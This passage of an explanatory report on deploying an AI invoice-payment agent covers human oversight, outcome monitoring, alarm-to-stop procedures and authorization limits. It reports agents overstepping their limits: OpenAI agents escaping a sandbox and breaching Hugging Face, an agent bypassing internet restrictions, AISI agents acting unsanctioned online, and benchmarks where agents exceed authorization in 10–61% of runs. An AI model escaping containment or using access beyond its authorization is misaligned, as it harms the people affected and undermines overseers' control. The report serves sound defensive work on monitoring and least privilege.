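
A clerk can notice things that no rule anticipates, but people are poor at watching a system that is nearly always right. Hsu and colleagues cite decades of research on automation, starting with Bainbridge's work on supervisors, which found that people in this role become slow, disengaged and prone to approving by reflex. Rao and colleagues also quote a warning that people may be unable to keep up with live monitoring as systems become faster and more complex.

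False alarms probably make this worse. When unusual invoices are rare and only 14% of alarms are right, a clerk who investigates seven alarms will typically find one real problem. The clerk might understandably begin to dismiss them, even though each is worth three times the cost of a check. If clerks caught only 39% of the errors in flagged invoices, as programmers did with silent defects in an earlier experiment, the cost with the monitor would be about 9,300 dollars instead of 4,335.

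Hsu and colleagues use the approval logs, rather than the software's settings, to decide whether an agent is actually at T2, where a person approves every payment. They would check how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows them the specific thing the action will affect. They consider the institution's own logs necessary even when an independent assessor runs the other tests, because staff behavior can be observed only in the real deployment.

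The logs may not show whether a clerk is checking the payments, though. If the agent is right 99% of the time, an attentive clerk has a 37% chance of finding nothing to reject in 100 payments. A clerk who approves everything without looking would leave the same record of rejections. Approval times help to separate the two, but a skilled clerk might check a payment quickly, and an inattentive one might take a break before approving it.

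Hsu and colleagues therefore suggest a habituation test. The institution occasionally inserts a harmless but materially wrong proposal into the queue, records whether the reviewer catches it, and blocks the action if the reviewer doesn't. The invoice company could plant a payment for $3,200 against an order for $2,300. This measures the clerk's detection rate directly, but a precise estimate requires many planted errors. If a clerk catches 16 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The test may also overstate the clerk's usual detection rate, because planting errors makes mistakes more common, which could keep the clerk more alert than the agent's own rare mistakes would.

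At T3 the clerk takes over only when the agent asks, so the handoff has to work. Hsu and colleagues would measure whether the agent asks at the right moments, how long the person takes to acknowledge the request and then to gain competent control, what information they receive, and what the agent does in the meantime. A clerk who opens a referred invoice within a minute but needs twenty more to work out whether the agent has already sent the money does not have competent control until those twenty minutes have passed.

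Forcing people to engage may help, and Hsu and colleagues suggest doing so when particular hazards or regulatory triggers arise. For a large payment, the clerk might have to type the last four digits of the account number in the supplier file before the approval button works. This takes time, so the company would have to reserve it for a few kinds of payment.

### Watching the success rate

These methods all look at individual cases, but to find out whether the agent still performs as claimed, the company needs to know the outcomes of its decisions. Rao and colleagues quote research that describes the correct answers for deployed systems as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". A supplier who wasn't paid will complain within weeks, but one who was paid twice may say nothing, and a fraud may be discovered only at the annual audit.

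The company can detect some changes without outcome data. If the share of long invoices grows, it can recalculate the overall failure rate the same day from the rates it has measured for each kind of invoice. But it can't detect a change in those rates, such as one caused by a new model version, from the inputs alone.

Detecting that kind of change requires a sample of checked payments and a threshold for acting on the results. Participants in NIST's workshops wanted such thresholds and asked whether anyone had established the performance baselines needed to set them. The invoice company has a baseline failure rate of 1%. It could check 50 random payments a week and raise an alarm if it finds three or more errors. At the baseline rate, this would produce a false alarm about once every 72 weeks.

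If the failure rate jumped to 5%, each weekly sample would have a 46% chance of triggering the alarm, so on average the alarm would take just over two weeks. By then the agent would have paid about 500 more invoices and made about 20 more errors than usual, costing 4,000 dollars. If a check could determine whether an invoice was paid correctly only a month after payment, the agent would pay another 1,000 invoices before the alarm, adding about 40 extra errors and 8,000 dollars. The sampling would cost almost 1,100 dollars a month. A larger sample would detect the change sooner but reduce the saving that justified using the agent.

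A live score for the agent's trustworthiness cannot replace measuring its outcomes. Ding and colleagues stress that their chatbot never observes its actual trustworthiness on the task. An observer's judgements moved the chatbot's score, but they did not treat those judgements as measurements of output quality. People who saw "0.93" on the invoice agent's dashboard might therefore mistake it for a success rate, even though it was not calculated from the number of correct payments.

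### From alarm to stop

Even an accurate alarm doesn't help if the agent keeps running. One participant in NIST's workshops said it was unclear what the plan was when someone detected an anomaly, and OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that an agent can keep running after an alarm even at a company with a large safety staff. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity weeks earlier, on June 27, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

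In August OpenAI adopted a stricter procedure. Fortune reports that the company's monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must now pause the run immediately.

The procedure did not work as intended on September 20, when an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, which caused confusion about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which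 cites OpenAI's own report.

If the acknowledgement came when the review began, the run continued for up to 2 hours and 48 minutes after the agent got through. Instant detection would have removed at most 15 of those minutes. Almost all the delay came from deciding what to do and stopping the run, so a more sensitive monitor would have made little difference.

OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert around 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. That would have left ample time to intervene. But OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, so the replay did not test it on an unfamiliar problem, and a replay can't show whether the staff would have stopped the agents.

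The invoice agent could do damage faster. Its domain allows payments of up to 5,000 dollars each and 50,000 dollars a day, so ten payments of the maximum size would reach the daily limit, probably within minutes. If a clerk took two and a half hours to respond, only the daily limit would cap the loss.

Software can shorten the delay by responding before a person decides, and it needn't stop the agent completely. Bensalem and colleagues describe an "autonomy envelope" with three parts: the agent's level of autonomy, the actions and tools it may use, and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. When conditions deteriorate, the software tightens the envelope. In their example, a hospital robot may still use a dim corridor if it stays below a set speed. After an alarm, the software could withdraw the invoice agent's permission to release payments but let it continue comparing records and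 preparing payments for a clerk.

A false alarm does little harm with an automatic hold of this kind, since the supplier gets the money only a few hours late. The company could probably tolerate the hold at 45 false alarms per 1,000 invoices. A response that is hard to reverse, such as cancelling an order, should wait for a person to approve it. The company would also have to rehearse the hold by triggering an alarm on purpose and timing how long payments continue. If they continue for twenty minutes and the bank settles transfers in ten, the hold takes effect too late to protect those payments.

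## Whether agents stay inside the boundary they are given

A driverless taxi usually leaves its domain because conditions change around it, but an agent can also leave by choosing an action outside it, as when the invoice agent changes a supplier's bank details. The company can write the boundary into the agent's instructions or enforce it in the software around the model. An instructed boundary, such as "do not change supplier details", works only if the agent follows it. An enforced boundary holds even if the agent tries to cross it, for example because the agent's credentials don't allow it to edit the supplier file. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes an agent's technical permission as whatever the platform won't stop. An agent can overstep wherever that permission is wider than its authorized scope.

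### How often agents overstep

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stay within a boundary set by instructions when no software enforces it. They started with 44 documented cases in which an agent did more than its user had authorized. In one, a user wanted help with a programming error and allowed the agent to consult a forum, but the agent also posted there through the user's account. For each case, they wrote down the instruction, the criteria for completing the task and the actions that would exceed the authorization. They then created 286 tasks, which they call AuthorizationBench, by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent.

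In the test environment, the agent could always complete the task properly, but no access control stopped it from overstepping. It could also ask a simulated user questions, and the user approved anything within the authorization and refused the rest. The 24 configurations combined four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses. Each configuration attempted every task once, for a total of 6,864 runs. A language model judged the records. In 97 of 100 sampled runs, it agreed with a human judge about whether the agent had overstepped.

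Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, because it helped one model and hurt another:

| Model | Overstepping at low effort | Overstepping at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% |
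| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% |
| All four | 19.3% | 19.1% |

Task success did not indicate whether an agent had stayed within its authorization. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs where they completed the task, and configurations that completed more tasks didn't overstep less. A company that counted only correct payments would therefore miss most of this behaviour.

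On matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped their boundary more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%). An example of ordinary pressure is an approved procedure that takes more steps than a shortcut.

### What the rate does and doesn't measure

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep on one of them. This goes beyond their evidence, because they built the tasks from known failures and put pressure on the agent in each, and nobody has measured how often such situations arise in everyday use. The true rate in these tasks could also be higher than the measured 19.2%, since the judge looked only for the actions on each task's list. No run was meant to last more than five minutes, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work for days.

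*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates on another benchmark. Each of its 648 test cases had an adequate authorized route and a tempting unauthorized shortcut. Across 25,207 runs with 13 models, the most capable models exceeded their authorization at rates of 43% to 61%, although 86% of the tasks were completed without overstepping in at least one run. The rates may differ from AuthorizationBench's largely because of how tempting the tasks were, which is another reason not to assume either rate applies to invoices.

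Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of their tasks three times in each configuration. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of the task-configuration pairs. If each run had an independent 19% chance of overstepping, the figure would have been about 47%. The same agent therefore tends to overstep on the same tasks, and a well-drawn domain might exclude them.

### Asking before acting

Agents consulted the user before completing the task in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. Asking may not have caused the difference, because the agents chose when to ask. Some tasks may have made the boundary easier to notice, which would lead to more questions and fewer violations even if asking had no effect. The association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and field of work, but they couldn't adjust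 for everything.

Agents also often asked too late. In 68.4% of the runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked a question, the first question came after the first violation. The simulated user refused every request to overstep, but people in an experiment described earlier often approved overreaching actions, so telling agents to ask more often might help less with real clerks.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests how models decide whether to ask before acting. Each of its 156 short scenarios has an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The scenarios include 48 matched pairs that are meant to differ in only one respect, such as whether the agent moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently. Each of ten models judged every scenario five times.

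The models were good at recognizing actions that nobody had requested. When Pochampally changed the instruction so that it no longer asked for the proposed action, the share of trials in which a model chose to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. Making an action irreversible had a smaller effect, of 17 to 63 points.

But the models were less cautious when they had to do the work. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools and no longer showed the model a proposed action. Every model asked the user less often than it had when judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but asked a question in only 4.2% of the tasks. The two tests differ in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Whatever the cause, if the invoice company wants to know whether its agent will refer a doubtful invoice, it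 can't find out by describing one and asking what the agent would do.

### Writing the boundary into the instructions

Agents do much better when the boundary is explicit. Pochampally gave three of the models written policies that settled whether to act or ask. The models' accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, ranged from 97.3% to 100%, and all six errors were unnecessary questions.

Coding agents show a similar effect. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) compared versions of the same harmless request with and without a statement of what the user had authorized. Claude Code took out-of-scope actions in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. Qu and colleagues suspect that agents match their actions against the wording of the statement instead of working out the boundary from the task. If so, a test whose prompt states the boundary will overstate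 how well an agent stays inside it when its everyday instructions don't state it.

The company should therefore write its prohibitions into the agent's instructions and test the agent with exactly those words. The evidence that agents follow such rules is still limited. In Pochampally's most realistic check, which used 17 decision points from a retail benchmark, no model attempted an unauthorized action. Even if all 17 had required the model to hold back, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 16%, at 95% confidence.

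Users' complaints are less reassuring. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts. In 13.0% of these failures, the agent ignored an explicit instruction. Another 15.7% concerned the limits of the agent's autonomy, mostly because the agent did work outside the task (7.5%) or took consequential actions without permission (4.2%). Unnecessary questions made up only 1.2% of failures.

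These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. People are more likely to post about failures that annoy them, and much of the discussion is about coding. Many of the posts also predate the models Pochampally tested.

Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users to rate examples of the failures, with 14 to 17 people rating each of 23 categories. The failures they rated most severe tended to be those they expected to be hardest to notice. Only 5 of 17 said they had experienced an agent bypassing a security control, but others may have missed it. The invoice company therefore shouldn't treat a lack of complaints from its clerks as evidence that the agent stays within bounds. It would have to search the records of the agent's tool calls.

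### A boundary nobody wrote down

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw agents take unsanctioned actions on the live internet. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 such actions directed at real people and organizations. One model, Claude Mythos 5, took 17 of them, mostly as part of one sustained line of activity. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

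AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The public doesn't get the models in this form, so 10 runs in 122 doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work. In some runs, a configuration error led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended scope. But agents sometimes overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed.

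The agents used access they already had for something outside their assignment, without breaking out of their sandbox. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure. He contrasts it with a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls, as OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face.

AISI acknowledges that it hadn't specifically told the agents to avoid such uses of the internet, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told. The agents were therefore neither told of the boundary nor prevented from crossing it. The incident shows the danger of expecting agents to infer a boundary, but it isn't evidence that they ignore explicit instructions. AISI concluded that containment shouldn't depend on the model refraining from testing its limits, and it is introducing narrower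 network controls.

### What enforced limits achieve

The usual principle for enforced limits is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its job. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes five levels at which to apply it. For the invoice agent, they might look like this:

| Level | Possible limit on the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Tools available | It has no tool for editing the supplier file |
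| Each use of a tool | It can release a payment only after it has read the delivery record |
| Details of the action | Software takes the account number from the supplier file and blocks payments above 5,000 dollars |
| Data returned | It receives only the records for the current invoice |
| Delegation | It cannot create other agents or pass on its access |

A closed list of tools is the simplest of these limits. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool an agent can see as part of its standing authority, whether or not the agent uses it. This is sensible because agents often use more power than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, although a weaker one would have been enough. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their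 Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that models choose over-privileged tools more often after a tool has temporarily failed.

Access that an agent doesn't need can also help an attacker. *Permitted but Unauthorized* describes an agent that sorted bug reports for the Cline project and shared credentials with the system that released new versions. An attacker compromised the agent, which led to an unauthorized release that affected a tool with millions of users. Separate credentials would have kept the damage from reaching the release system.

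Spending caps, such as the invoice agent's daily limit, bound the loss from permitted payments. Requiring approval lets a person stop an irreversible action before the agent takes it. The company could require approval only for these actions, so that clerks have fewer requests to review and more time for each.

Enforced limits are also easier to verify than instructed ones. An engineer can check that the agent can't edit the supplier file by trying to edit it with the agent's credentials. If the software always applies the same rule, the engineer doesn't need 299 trials to establish a rate, because the claim is based on the software's design, as it is for a platform's ceiling.

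### What can still go wrong inside the limits

Enforced limits restrict the effects of an agent's mistakes, not how often it makes them. Permitted actions can also combine to produce an outcome nobody listed. Suppose the agent pays an invoice correctly but records the payment against the wrong purchase order. The right order then looks unpaid, so a duplicate invoice can pass every automated check and the agent may pay it. Over 20 steps, five permitted operations can occur in about 95 trillion sequences, so the company can't review them one by one. It can add rules for the dangerous combinations it foresees, such as requiring software to record each payment against the order the agent matched.

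*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking, before installation, how several agents' permissions might combine. This check could identify combinations that need an approval step or narrower access. Even then, *Permitted but Unauthorized* raises the possibility that an agent blocked from one harmful action could cause the same harm through permitted actions.

Software can't enforce the conditions that take judgement, such as whether an invoice is an ordinary request for payment. The company has to instruct the agent to refer other invoices to a clerk, then measure how often it does so.

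Suppose 40 of every 1,000 invoices that pass the machine checks contain settlement offers, which the agent should refer, and the agent makes errors on 1% of the other 960. If it also paid 19% of the settlement invoices, about the average rate of overstepping in AuthorizationBench, about 1.8% of its payments would be wrong. If it paid 61% of them, the highest rate that Cao and colleagues report for the most capable models, about 3.5% would be wrong. The company can leave payments unchecked only if fewer than 2.5% of them are wrong, a limit the agent would exceed if it paid more than about 37% of the settlement invoices.

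That assumes each error costs 200 dollars. If accepting a settlement by mistake cost 2,000 dollars, the agent could pay at most 3.6% of those invoices. To show with 95% confidence that the agent meets this limit, the company would need to test it on 82 independent invoices with settlement offers, and the agent would have to refer all of them. An instructed boundary can therefore be part of a capability specification, provided the company measures how often the agent obeys it.

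### The cost of narrow limits

The company could make its agent safer by lowering the cap on each payment from 5,000 dollars to 1,000. If 30% of the 900 ordinary invoices each month exceed 1,000 dollars, 270 of them would then go to a clerk. In the earlier figures, each check costs 5 dollars and prevents an expected loss of 2 dollars, so the lower cap would cost a net 810 dollars a month, or 30% of the 2,700 dollars the company saves by checking only unusual invoices. The largest possible wrong payment would fall by 4,000 dollars. If the earlier figures leave out such rare large losses, the lower cap is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one about every five months.

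To decide which tools to remove, the company could measure how much each one contributes. *PRISM* (2026) defines a tool's necessity as the change in success when the agent can't use it:

necessity = Pr(success | tool available) − Pr(success | tool withheld).

A tool with a necessity near zero is a good candidate for removal. But if two tools can each fetch the delivery record, both will score near zero, even though the agent fails if both are removed. *PRISM* therefore trains a model to predict success with any set of tools, so that testers don't have to try every combination.

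Limits that are too narrow can also pressure an agent to overstep them. One of the ordinary pressures in AuthorizationBench was an authorized route that was awkward to use, and AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks encourage models to break rules. The invoice agent should therefore always have a permitted way to give up, such as referring the invoice to a clerk, and the company shouldn't count a justified referral as a failure.

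Somebody also has to maintain the limits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but demanding, because every new capability needs configuring. Asking for approval is simpler to set up but encourages the reflexive approval described earlier. Anthropic's alternative is a classifier that checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that this classifier caught more dangerous actions in internal tests than developers did when approving actions by hand, and that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and a classifier can miss dangerous actions, so a company would have to test it like any other monitor.

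The trade-off is harder for a general-purpose agent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that ordinary programs have developers who can write an access policy, whereas an agent may have only a user who describes a task and knows little about security. One model can also perform so many functions that no short list of permissions suits them all. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that developers are tempted by this flexibility to grant broad access from the start. It recommends judging limits by how many attacks they stop, how often they block legitimate work, and how much they burden users.

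Narrow limits do little to hinder the invoice agent, because the job needs only a few tools and the company knows which ones. If the accounts staff also want help with letters and travel, the company could install a second agent with its own credentials and no access to payments. The company would still have to check what the two agents could do together.
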